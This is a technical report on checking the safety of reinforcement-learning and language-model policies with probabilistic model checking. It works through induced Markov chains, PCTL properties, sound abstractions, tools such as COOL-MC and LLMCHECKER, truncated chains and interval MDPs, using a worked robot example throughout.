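# Verifying safety properties of learned policies through extracted finite-state abstractions

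## What does it mean to check a learned policy on a finite model?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions, usually in a simulator, and rewarding it for good results. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state the program can encounter. The rule is now usually a neural network. Researchers have trained neural-network policies, some by reinforcement learning and some by other methods, to steer aircraft away from one another, dose antibiotics and decide which bridges to repair. Rewards push a policy towards good results on average but do not guarantee that it keeps out of the states its designers most want to avoid, so someone has to check whether it does.

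One way to check a policy is with a model checker, which takes a finite description of a system and a precisely stated property, explores every possible execution of that description, and either confirms the property or returns an execution that violates it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model checking with falsification, which only searches for failures and doesn't prove the property holds if it finds none. A network that reads positions and speeds as real numbers acts in infinitely many states, so a model checker can't explore them exhaustively. The usual remedy is to build a small finite model, in which each state represents a set of the original states, and run the model checker on that. How much the result tells us about the policy depends on how the finite model relates to it.

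### From a policy to a Markov chain

The standard starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP). *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, including one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. Labels such as "unsafe" mark the states that matter for the property. An MDP also has rewards, which a safety check can ignore. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) describes each transition as a choice of action, which the MDP leaves open, followed by a random draw of the next state from the distribution the MDP specifies.

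A policy chooses which action to take in an MDP. Forejt and colleagues call it an "adversary", and others call it a "strategy" or "scheduler". In general, a policy may use the whole history so far and may choose actions at random. The simplest kind is memoryless and deterministic, meaning that it looks only at the current state and always picks the same action there. Once such a policy π fixes the action in every state, only chance determines the next state, and the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the one the MDP assigns to s′ after action π(s) in s. The result is the induced Markov chain, which is the model we would like to check.

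The rest of the report uses one small example. A robot has to cross a platform to a goal. From the start it enters one of two states near the edge, n1 with probability 0.9 or n2 with probability 0.1. In either state it can go slow or fast. It falls with probability 0.02 if it goes slow and 0.3 if it goes fast. If it doesn't fall, it reaches the goal. The trained policy goes slow in n1 and fast in n2.

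| State | Probability of entering it | Policy's action | Probability of falling there |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.9 | slow | 0.02 |
| n2 | 0.1 | fast | 0.3 |

The unsafety probability is the probability of ever reaching a state labelled unsafe, here "fallen". For the robot it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.018 + 0.03 = 0.048. The 10% of runs that pass through n2 account for 62.5% of this risk.

The value 0.048 is easier to judge when compared with what other policies could achieve. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies for the same MDP as reference values. For reachability, memoryless deterministic policies can attain both. A robot that always goes slow falls with probability 0.02, and one that always goes fast falls with probability 0.3, so the trained policy is close to the minimum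 but not optimal.

Gross reports the same kind of comparison for a less simplified case, a network trained to maintain three bridges on a shared budget. The policy violates the safety requirement with probability 3.5% over a 20-year planning horizon, although the best achievable probability is 0%. Gross also warns that the model's deterioration rates and transition probabilities are invented. The 3.5% figure is therefore valid for the Markov chain but gives an engineer little information about any actual bridge.

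### Computing the probability, and stating the requirement

Often the question has a deadline: how likely is an unsafe state within k steps? This is the bounded unsafety probability, and a short recursion computes it. Write p(s, k) for the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps, and P(s, s′) for the chain's probability of moving from s to s′. In the form that Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it:

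- p(s, k) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- p(s, 0) = 0 if s is not unsafe;
- p(s, k) = the sum, over all possible next states s′, of P(s, s′) × p(s′, k − 1), in every other case.

The probability of failure is 1 for a run that has already failed and 0 for a safe run with no steps left. Otherwise, it is the average of the failure probabilities after the next step, weighted by how likely each next state is. For the robot, p(n1, 1) = 0.02 and p(n2, 1) = 0.3. From the start, p(start, 1) = 0, since one step only brings the robot to the edge, and p(start, 2) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048. A longer deadline doesn't change this probability, because every run reaches the goal or ends in a fall within two steps.

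Most systems don't end so conveniently, and for them the deadline matters a great deal. Forejt and colleagues give a three-state chain in which the system moves from its first state to its second, and from the second either reaches a target with probability 0.3 or returns to the first with probability 0.7. They label the target a success. If the target were a crash instead, the crash probability would be 0.3 within two steps and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 within four. Without a deadline it would be 1, because the system would keep returning to the second state, with the same 0.3 risk each time, until it crashed.

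The unbounded probability is the limit of p(s, k) as k grows. Value iteration, a popular way to approximate it, runs the recursion until the values stop changing much. Forejt and colleagues caution that this stopping rule doesn't guarantee the stated precision. In one of their examples, the iteration stops at 0.74849 with a threshold of 0.001, but the exact answer is 0.75. Because the iteration approaches the true value from below, stopping early understates the danger. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), standard value iteration in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds, with no sound stopping rule, until about a decade before that paper. Later methods such as interval iteration supply one, so even with a perfect model, the accuracy of the result depends on the algorithm the model checker uses.

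A requirement also needs a precise form. The usual language is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which goes back to Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*. Their motivating example was a service that must answer a request within 2 seconds with probability at least 98%. In the notation of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, a requirement for the robot could be

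P<=0.05 [ F<=2 "fallen" ]

The formula means "the probability that the robot reaches a fallen state within two steps is at most 0.05." P stands for probability and F for "finally", meaning at some point in the future. Dropping the "<=2" after F removes the deadline. The formula is either true or false, and for our robot it is true because 0.048 is below 0.05. Writing P=? in place of the bound makes PRISM report the probability itself, calculated from the initial state.

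### Why checking single decisions does not settle safety

Mature tools can prove properties of a neural network directly, for every input in a given region. If one of them could prove that the network never picks a bad action, the finite model might seem unnecessary.

Those tools mostly examine one evaluation of the network at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and distinguish it from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. All but three of the methods in their table are step-wise. They point out that a policy can be robust at each step and still violate safety over a long run, because its actions determine which states it meets next and errors compound.

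A proof about the robot's network alone cannot establish the unsafety probability, because that probability also depends on the environment. Suppose a verifier has proved the network's full behavior, which is to choose slow in n1 and fast in n2. If the environment changes so that the robot enters each state half of the time, the unsafety probability becomes 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.16, more than three times its previous value, even though the network's decisions are the same.

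ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a real example. Its designers compressed a huge lookup table of turn advisories into a set of neural networks, and the early networks became a standard benchmark for verification tools. A typical benchmark property requires the network to command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead checked whether the aircraft collide. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Their search usually found near mid-air collisions in less than a minute, and these recurred when they ran the original networks from the same starting positions. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned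 it back in.

Ordinary simulation would have been a poor substitute for that search. Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. With the two aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 collisions. With the aircraft starting at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most of those batches contained none.

Single-decision checks can establish the safety of a whole sequence of decisions when a separate proof shows that they suffice. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which damages the kidneys at high concentrations. The network must satisfy a property about one dose at a time. If the present concentration is below the safe limit, then the present concentration plus the peak that the new dose will add must also be below it. The paper then uses a proof assistant (software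 that checks mathematical proofs) to prove that a controller with this property never takes the concentration above the limit, however many doses it gives. The proof works because each dose leaves the concentration below the limit, so the same property applies to the next dose.

Every action the robot takes near the edge carries some chance of a fall, so no set of decisions is completely safe. The check must therefore determine how much risk accumulates, which requires the environment's probabilities as well as the network's choices.

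### Abstraction and soundness

An abstraction replaces the original system with a smaller model by grouping states. Each state of the smaller model, called an abstract state, stands for a set of original, or concrete, states. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) showed how to construct an abstract model of a program without examining the full model. This is necessary for neural-network policies because the full model is typically infinite.

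Grouping states loses information, which can add behaviour to the model or remove it. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, classify abstractions by which of these errors they allow. An over-approximation loosens constraints, so the abstract model can do everything the original can and possibly more. If the abstract model satisfies a safety requirement, the original does too. An under-approximation removes behaviour, so any violation in the abstract model is also a violation in the original, but finding no violation does not prove the original safe.

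An abstraction is sound if safety in the finite model implies safety in the real system. For probabilistic safety, the probability of unsafe behavior computed on the finite model must be an upper bound on the true probability.

Merging the robot's two edge states gives a single abstract state N, which the robot enters with probability 1. The policy goes slow in one of the merged states and fast in the other, so the abstract model has to allow both actions in N. The merged model is therefore an MDP again, even though the policy picks a single action in each original state. Assuming the worst choice, which is fast, gives an upper bound of 0.3 on the unsafety probability.

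The bound is sound, since the exact value, 0.048, is at most 0.3. But it is as loose as it could be, because 0.3 is the maximum over all policies, reached by a robot that always goes fast, and one could have computed it without looking at the network. Merging lost the one fact that makes this policy tolerable, which is that it goes fast only in the state it seldom enters. Splitting N again would restore the exact value, and "How does refinement work when the property is a probability?" shows how a procedure can find such a split automatically.

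Bacci and Parker prove the general version of this result for policies that may choose actions at random, in an environment that responds deterministically to each action. The abstraction must meet three conditions. For each action, the successor of every concrete state in an abstract state must lie inside the corresponding abstract successor. The bounds on the probability that the policy takes each action must hold for every concrete state in the abstract state. An abstract state must count as failed if any concrete state in it has failed. Under these conditions, the maximum probability of failure within k steps from an abstract state in the abstract model is at least the true probability from any concrete state in that abstract state.

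The earlier recursion shows, by induction on the number of steps left, that the abstract value is at least the true one. With no steps left, this holds because a failed concrete state always belongs to a failed abstract state. Suppose it holds for k − 1 steps. With k steps left, the abstract state has at least one choice that matches what the policy does in the concrete state. Each successor's abstract value is at least its true value, so the weighted sum for that choice is at least the true sum. Taking the maximum over all choices cannot lower it.

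The argument does not work in reverse, so a high number on the abstract model is not evidence that the policy is dangerous. The robot's merged model gives 0.3 and fails the requirement of at most 0.05, but the real policy passes. This false alarm is harmless for safety, but someone must either find out that it is false or discard a policy that was good enough, and an analysis that always raises the alarm is useless.

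The other error is a missed violation, where the finite model passes and the real system fails. That is the dangerous one, and soundness exists to exclude it. (Readers who consult the older literature should be careful with the vocabulary. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call a false alarm a "false negative" and a missed violation a "false positive", the reverse of the usage in medicine.)

### Derived and learned abstractions

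Whether an abstraction is sound depends on where it came from. A derived abstraction is computed by proof from the network's weights and a known model of the environment. Bacci and Parker use a derived abstraction, and so does *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which divides the states of an aircraft encounter into cells, over-approximates the actions that the network can choose, and computes the maximum probability of eventually reaching a near mid-air collision. A derived abstraction is built to err towards false alarms, so it misses a violation only if there is a mistake in the proof, the software or the environment model.

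A learned abstraction gets its states, transitions or probabilities from data, which is useful because many systems have no environment model to start from. Bacci and Parker contrast their own method with one that needs no such model, but learns an approximation of the environment and offers a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Such a guarantee holds up to a stated error, with a stated confidence over the random data. It can be good enough, but it is weaker than soundness and needs a separate statistical argument, because an estimate from data is not automatically an upper bound. For instance, a model of the robot whose probabilities are counted from recorded runs can give a risk in N below 0.048 just as easily as above it.

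A proof may also cover a different system from the original one. Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so the set of possible inputs is finite and they can run the network on each one. For an aircraft flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases. They state that this does not show that the original, unrounded system is safe. The rounding changes the policy instead of over-approximating it, so the proof applies only if the operator installs the rounding step along with the network.

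Derived abstractions can also be wrong because the environment model may not match the real environment. If the real platform is a little more slippery than the modelled one, going slow might end in a fall with probability 0.05 instead of the modelled 0.02. The true unsafety probability would then be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075, which exceeds the required maximum of 0.05. Even a flawless analysis of the network would still give 0.048 and pass the policy if it used the modelled 0.02.

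## When can the policy's own Markov chain be built state by state?

Merging states is useful when a model is too large to list, but the robot's model has only a handful of states, so we had no practical reason to merge any. When the environment model is finite and the policy visits a manageable part of it, we can build the induced Markov chain one state at a time and compute the unsafety probability on it. This involves no over-approximation, so the false alarm from the merged model cannot arise.

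### Running the network on one state at a time

COOL-MC, which Gross and three co-authors introduced in 2022, is an open-source tool for this job. It connects trained policies to Storm, a probabilistic model checker that reads PRISM's modelling language. The user supplies an MDP of the environment, a trained network and a PCTL property. The tool then proceeds as follows:

1. Begin at the initial state.
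2. If the chain already contains the state, or if nothing beyond it can affect the property, go no further from there.
3. Otherwise, add the state and its labels to the chain, and run the network on it to get an action.
4. Look up where that action can lead in the MDP. Copy those transitions and their probabilities into the chain, and ignore every other action.
5. Return to step 2 for each of the next states.
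6. When no unvisited states remain, pass the chain to Storm.

In the robot example, the network outputs "slow" in n1, so the tool adds a transition to the fall state with probability 0.02 and one to the goal with probability 0.98. In n2 the network outputs "fast", and these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The finished chain has five states, and Storm would compute a fall probability of 0.048.

The procedure only runs the network, so the number and type of its layers don't matter. (General model checkers perform poorly when the network itself is encoded in the model; see "How does refinement work when the property is a probability?".) The procedure does require discrete states and actions, and a memoryless policy, because it must determine what the policy does in a state from a single query.

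A network can choose an action that the MDP doesn't allow in the current state, such as a repair plan that exceeds the remaining budget in the bridge study. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, which in Gross's model is to leave all three bridges alone. The 3.5% violation probability therefore applies to the network together with this rule, and an operator who handled over-budget plans differently would be running a different policy.

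### A blood bank, and the point where memory runs out

Blood platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many throws some away, and one that orders too few runs out. In 2026 Gross trained a network to choose the daily order and checked it with COOL-MC. Each state records the weekday, the pending order, the stock at each remaining shelf life, and whether an order or a day's demand comes next. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states and 20,369,593 transitions. The policy's Markov chain for checking whether the bank runs out has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions.

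On this chain, the probability that the stock hits zero within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) is 2.9%. The probability of filling the store completely, which risks waste, is 1.05%. Storm could still analyse the whole MDP, and the best possible policy would run out with a probability of about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, far lower than the trained network's.

Gross also computed a 1.5% probability that the bank runs out without its stock ever dropping below five units beforehand. In about half of all stockouts, then, a low-stock alarm set at five units would not have sounded beforehand. Gross describes the other half as gradual declines, but the query doesn't quite establish that, because this half also includes runs in which the stock fell below five units, recovered, and later ran out in a single day.

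With a chain this small, one can also alter the policy and rebuild the chain. Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which changed the action in 11.8% of the reachable states but lowered the stockout probability only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Cutting off the network's input for the freshest stock raised the stockout probability more than elevenfold.

The 2.9% is exact, up to a small numerical error in Storm, for this network in this MDP. It applies to a real blood bank only if the MDP is right. The demand figures come from one regional bank in the Netherlands, and the model caps demand at 20 units a day, which removes the largest spikes. Very rare shortages depend on such spikes, so 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a fact about the model and not about any actual store. The MDP in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) comes from patient records, so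 its transition probabilities are themselves estimates, which the model checker treats as true. (For chains estimated from the logs of agents, see "How far can models counted from recorded runs be trusted?".)

Gross gives no running times for the platelet chain, but the larger bridge chain, with 27,856 states, took 51 seconds on the same type of processor with 16 GB of memory. Gross and co-authors reached the limit in their 2022 experiments, which they ran on a laptop with 8 GB. Their hardest task was to steer an agent around two moving obstacles on a grid.

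| Grid | States in full MDP | States in chain | Transitions in chain | Building time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 MDP, which has about 119 million transitions. The policy's Markov chain has a quarter as many and fit in memory, but it had almost as many states as the MDP. Three objects on 100 squares have 100³ = 1,000,000 possible arrangements, and the chain contains all of them. The platelet model's chain was much smaller because its policy keeps the stock within a narrow range, which a policy isn't guaranteed to do.

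### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability instead of always picking the same one. The original COOL-MC handled these by keeping only the likeliest action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead keep every action that has a positive probability and weight its transitions accordingly. With π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) for the MDP's probability of moving to s′, the chain's transition probability is

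P(s, s′) = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a|s) × Tr(s, a, s′).

Suppose our robot goes slow in n1 only 80% of the time and fast otherwise. Its probability of falling there is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.076, and its overall unsafety probability is 0.9 × 0.076 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0984. If we kept only the most likely action, we would still get 0.048 and accept a policy that violates the 0.05 limit.

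Gross and Spieker found a much worse case in a model of the video game Crazy Climber, where the player has to avoid falling objects. The collision probability is 0 when only the policy's most likely actions are kept, but 1 for the policy as trained. The property has no time limit, so a small chance of a bad move can add up to certainty if the game goes on long enough. The shortcut gave the right safety figures on their two other tasks, but only the full computation can confirm that.

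The full computation also produces a larger chain and takes longer. For Crazy Climber, the chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In every benchmark tested, the stochastic policy's chain had as many states as the whole MDP. A network that gives every action a nonzero probability can reach every state that any policy can reach, so the method loses its main saving.

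### A language model as the policy

The policy does not have to be a small network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a language model instead. For each state, an encoder writes a prompt that describes the task and the current situation. A parser then extracts an action from the model's reply, or uses a default if it finds no valid one. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply, which makes the policy deterministic. COOL-MC then builds the chain as before.

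The experiments tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole, and trading a stock without going bankrupt. In the taxi task, three models ran out of fuel with probability 1 and two never did, though one of those two had a chain of only six states, in which the parser rejected two replies. In the trading task, one model went bankrupt with probability 0.15, three never did, and one exceeded the five-hour time limit. Ordinary reinforcement-learning policies had a failure probability of 0 in both the taxi and trading tasks.

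On the lake, four of the five models fell in with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the reinforcement-learning policy. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but its chain has only four states, too few to reach the goal, which is six moves from the start. The numbers of states and transitions match a policy that answers "up" in every square of the top row and slides back and forth along the edge forever. The safety property alone doesn't distinguish such a policy from a competent one, so one would also have to check the probability of reaching the goal.

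The time needed to query the models is now a bigger obstacle than their low scores. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of the lake, or about 15 minutes per state. Building a chain with a million states is infeasible at that speed.

One way around this is to have the language model write the policy once instead of acting as the policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, two language models wrote the weights of small networks directly, and COOL-MC checked the result. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the network attained the best possible probability. In one run with a harder requirement about fuel reserves, the language model edited the weights to agree better with a set of known optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the edited network violated the requirement. As with the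 robot in n2, a few states can decide the outcome. A further round of edits, guided by the computed probability, repaired the network.

These verdicts on language models as policies hold for one prompt wording, one parser and one seed. When a language model is run with random sampling, as it normally is, the chain has to include the probability of each possible reply.

### Chains that have to be cut short

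An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the sampler draws one. This process is already a Markov chain, with the text so far as the state. It needs no environment model, which removes that source of error. But the vocabulary contains thousands of tokens, and the number of possible texts multiplies by that much at every step, so anyone who builds the chain has to leave most of it out.

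*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that builds a language model's Markov chain state by state. At each state, it keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or until it has k of them. The remaining probability goes to a sink, a state that the chain never leaves.

The robot shows what such a cut does to the result. Suppose the builder drops the branch through n2, because it has a probability of only 0.1, and sends that 0.1 to a sink. The remaining chain gives an unsafety probability of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Every path in it is a real path with its real probability, so the robot falls at least that often. Some of the dropped runs may also end in a fall, and in the worst case all of them do, which gives 0.018 + 0.1 = 0.118. The true value, 0.048, lies in between.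 In general,

P(unsafe in the cut chain) ≤ true P(unsafe) ≤ P(unsafe in the cut chain) + P(reaching a sink).

A safety claim needs the upper bound, on the right-hand side. The model checker reports 0.018 for the unsafe state, which is the lower bound on the left-hand side because the cut chain is an under-approximation. Comparing that number with a limit of 0.05 would be a mistake, even though the robot does meet the limit.

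A lower bound is still enough to show that something bad happens. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a probability of at least 0.33 of continuing with text close to the original over the next five tokens. Low lower bounds are harder to use. For the prompt "The player won because", LLMCHECKER computed a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B's next five tokens contained male-leaning wording, using 255,085 states and more than 13 hours. But with α set to 0.8, each step may discard 20% of the probability, and five such steps would discard 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Gross and colleagues don't report how much probability ended in sinks, so their result has no useful upper bound.

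Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, do report it, and prove the inequality above for properties of completed sequences. They use separate sinks for improbable, malformed and overlong sequences. They first test a small model that plans the manufacture of a part, where shaping operations must come before finishing ones. A version trained on 15% of the data scored 100% on its test set, and no plan in its cut chains broke the ordering rule. But on average over the parts tested, 9.3% of the probability went to the sinks, so at most 9.3% of sampled plans break the rule. Training on 70% of the data reduces this bound to 2.6%. Spieker and colleagues warn that a zero probability of violation in the cut chain doesn't certify that violations are absent.

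Restoring the most probable dropped branches narrows the gap slowly. For a version trained on 30% of the data, five rounds lowered the median sink probability from 4.8% to 3.5%. For the 70% version, reducing the cut-off for a single token from 0.5% to 0.01% still left about 1.9%, because the model spreads that probability over many unlikely continuations.

With a larger vocabulary, the interval can become so wide that it is almost useless. Their second model writes molecules as text and has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its chains averaged 13,150 states and took about nine minutes per prompt to build and check. Among the 90 prompts that yielded at least one chemically valid molecule, the cut chains completed a molecule with an average probability of 24.8%, and a valid one with 8.4%. The other 75.2% went to sinks. The average probability that the model writes a complete but invalid molecule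 for these prompts is therefore between 16.4% and 91.6%.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, design their search to narrow the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a reply is acceptable. The bounds start at 0 and 1. At each step, the verifier takes the most probable unchecked text. If the text is complete, the verifier tests whether it is acceptable; otherwise, it extends the text by every possible token. The gap always equals the probability still unresolved, so a user can stop at any time and have a valid interval. They prove that no other search order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

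They applied it to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, testing for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, it certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a sampling-based verifier did. The search only has to find enough bad replies to certify a prompt as risky, but to certify one as safe, it has to confirm enough acceptable replies to reach the required probability. If that probability is high, the search also has to cover unlikely replies, which take a lot of computation to explore.

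## How is a sound abstraction computed from the network's weights?

When the states are real-valued or too numerous to list, running the network on individual states is not enough. A sound finite model then needs a proof of what the network can do anywhere in a set of states, and the proof must start from the weights.

### Cells cut out by predicates

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) covers environments whose variables are bounded integers. An action may have several outcomes, but the model attaches no probabilities to them, so the method determines only whether the policy can reach an unsafe state, not how likely it is to do so. For our robot, the answer is yes because every action near the edge may end in a fall, so the method isn't helpful here. It suits systems in which a good policy can avoid unsafe states entirely.

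The user supplies a list of predicates, which are linear constraints on the variables such as x = 7 or x ≥ y. An abstract state is one assignment of true or false to all of them, and its cell is the set of concrete states that fit the assignment. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states. The model contains a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B if some concrete state in A meets all of these conditions:

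- the environment allows the action there;
- the action can lead from there into B;
- the network picks that action there.

The abstraction is sound because whenever the real policy takes a step, the concrete state it starts from meets the conditions for a matching transition, so the model contains one. Any real path to an unsafe state therefore has a matching path in the model, and if the model has no path to an unsafe state, the policy is safe. However, an unsafe path in the model doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe. The transitions into and out of an abstract state may depend on different concrete states, so the model can contain a path that no single run follows.

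### What the solver has to decide

Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the search for transitions with two variables, x and y, each between 0 and 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. One action subtracts 1 from x, and the environment allows it when x ≥ y. To find out whether this action can turn the predicate from true to false, write x′ for the new value of x and look for a solution of

x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y, with x, y and x′ between 0 and 5.

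An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether such a set of constraints has a solution. Here x = y = 1 is a solution, so the environment permits the transition.

Further constraints encode the policy. Each neuron gets variables for its input and output and an equation for its weighted sum, and the score of the action being checked must exceed the scores of all other actions. Suppose a tiny network gives "subtract" the score max(x − y, 0) and "wait" a constant score of 0.5. The solver must also satisfy max(x − y, 0) > 0.5. But the earlier constraints allow only integers with x = y, where "subtract" scores 0, so there is no solution and the transition is removed from the policy's model.

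The function max(a, 0) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most common building block of these networks. It outputs 0 if a is negative and a otherwise. A solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. The smallest policies in the experiments have two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, so a single query has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the search can still take too long. With the general-purpose solver Z3 alone, only a few of the abstractions were complete after 12 hours.

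Vinzent and colleagues therefore try faster checks first. Each one drops some of the constraints, so if it has no solution, the full query has none either. One check leaves out the network. Another allows fractional values for the variables, so it can use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. In the example, the fractional version has the solution x = 1.75, y = 1, where "subtract" scores 0.75 and x′ = 0.75 is below y. Because x must be an integer, this solution doesn't show whether the full query has one. The tool then uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 and running Marabou on each part. The splitting must end because the ranges are finite, and here it ends with no solution in any branch.

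Marabou also computes bounds on each neuron's weighted sum. If the sum can't change sign within the cell, Marabou drops one of the neuron's two cases from the exact query.

It is also sound to skip the exact query and keep every transition that passes the fractional check, because the extra transitions can only add false alarms. In the experiments, this was only slightly faster than branch and bound, so there was little reason to accept the extra false alarms.

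### What predicate abstraction proved

The test problems were a racetrack, towers of six or eight blocks, a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles, and a truck that must not cross a bridge while overloaded. For the blocks, the tool proved the policies safe from every start state once the predicates separated all variable values except move costs, which don't affect safety. For the puzzle, it proved safety from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states.

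On the racetrack, predicate abstraction proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, which made the abstraction the same as a full list of states. Enumerating the reachable states took less than a second there but ran out of its 4 GB of memory on all the other problems. A third approach, which unrolls the policy step by step inside one large query, found violations up to three steps from the start but never got beyond 12 steps.

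Coarse abstractions often took the longest to compute, even though they have fewer states, because a large cell leaves more neurons undecided and makes each query harder. This effect was strongest in the truck problem. When there were many predicates, however, the analysis was sometimes faster with the policy than without it, because the policy reaches only part of the state space.

Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand. ("When is a counterexample spurious, and how does refinement remove it?" covers how to derive them from failed checks.)

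### Interval MDPs for policies that randomise

This scheme doesn't work for a stochastic policy. Such a network usually gives every action a positive probability in every state, so the model would include every transition the environment allows. The important information is the probability of each action, which varies across a cell.

Bacci and Parker use an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. (Intervals can also come from data; see "Which errors does learning add, and which can be bounded?".) Each of their cells is a template polyhedron, which contains all states that lie below a given limit in each of a set of directions fixed in advance. Directions along the axes produce rectangles, and adding the diagonals produces octagons.

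The last layer of the network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. To find the range of each score over a cell, Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programming, which maximises or minimises a quantity under linear constraints while forcing some variables to be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input a and output z, they add a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value the neuron can take:

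0 ≤ z − a ≤ M × b and 0 ≤ z ≤ M × (1 − b).

If b = 0, then z = a. If b = 1, then z = 0 and a cannot be positive. Each neuron has the same two cases as before, so the computation required again grows quickly with the size of the network. Each action needs two such programs, one to find its highest score and one to find its lowest.

An action is most probable when its score is at its highest and all the others are at their lowest. (The printed formula uses 1 minus the lowest score for each of the other actions, but it should use the lowest score itself.) Suppose we retrain the robot with a randomised policy, and that over the merged state N the score of "slow" lies between 1 and 2 and that of "fast" between 0 and 0.5. The probability of going fast is then at most e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1) ≈ 0.38 and at least e^0 / (e^0 + e^2) ≈ 0.12. The true range may be narrower, since the highest score for "fast"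 and the lowest for "slow" may occur in different states.

For each action, further programs compute a polyhedron that contains every state the action can lead to from the cell. If the environment's equations are nonlinear, the tool encloses them between linear ones.

Robust value iteration then computes the bound. It uses the recursion for p(s, k) from the first section, but at each step it takes the worst probabilities that lie within the intervals and sum to 1. To find them, it gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first. In N, the worst case is going fast with probability 0.38 and slow with probability 0.62, which gives a risk of 0.38 × 0.3 + 0.62 × 0.02 ≈ 0.126.

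### The soundness theorem

Write P(s, k) for the true probability of failure within k steps from a concrete state s, and Q(c, k) for the value that robust value iteration computes for a cell c. Bacci and Parker's theorem from the first section then reads P(s, k) ≤ Q(c, k) for every state s in c. The intervals matter only in the inductive step of its proof. Let s_a be the state to which action a leads from s, and c_a the computed cell that contains s_a. If neither s nor c counts as failed, then

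Q(c, k) ≥ sum over a of π(a|s) × Q(c_a, k − 1) ≥ sum over a of π(a|s) × P(s_a, k − 1) = P(s, k).

The first step holds because the policy's real probabilities in s lie within the intervals and sum to 1, so the worst case can't be better than the result under those probabilities. The second step follows from the induction hypothesis.

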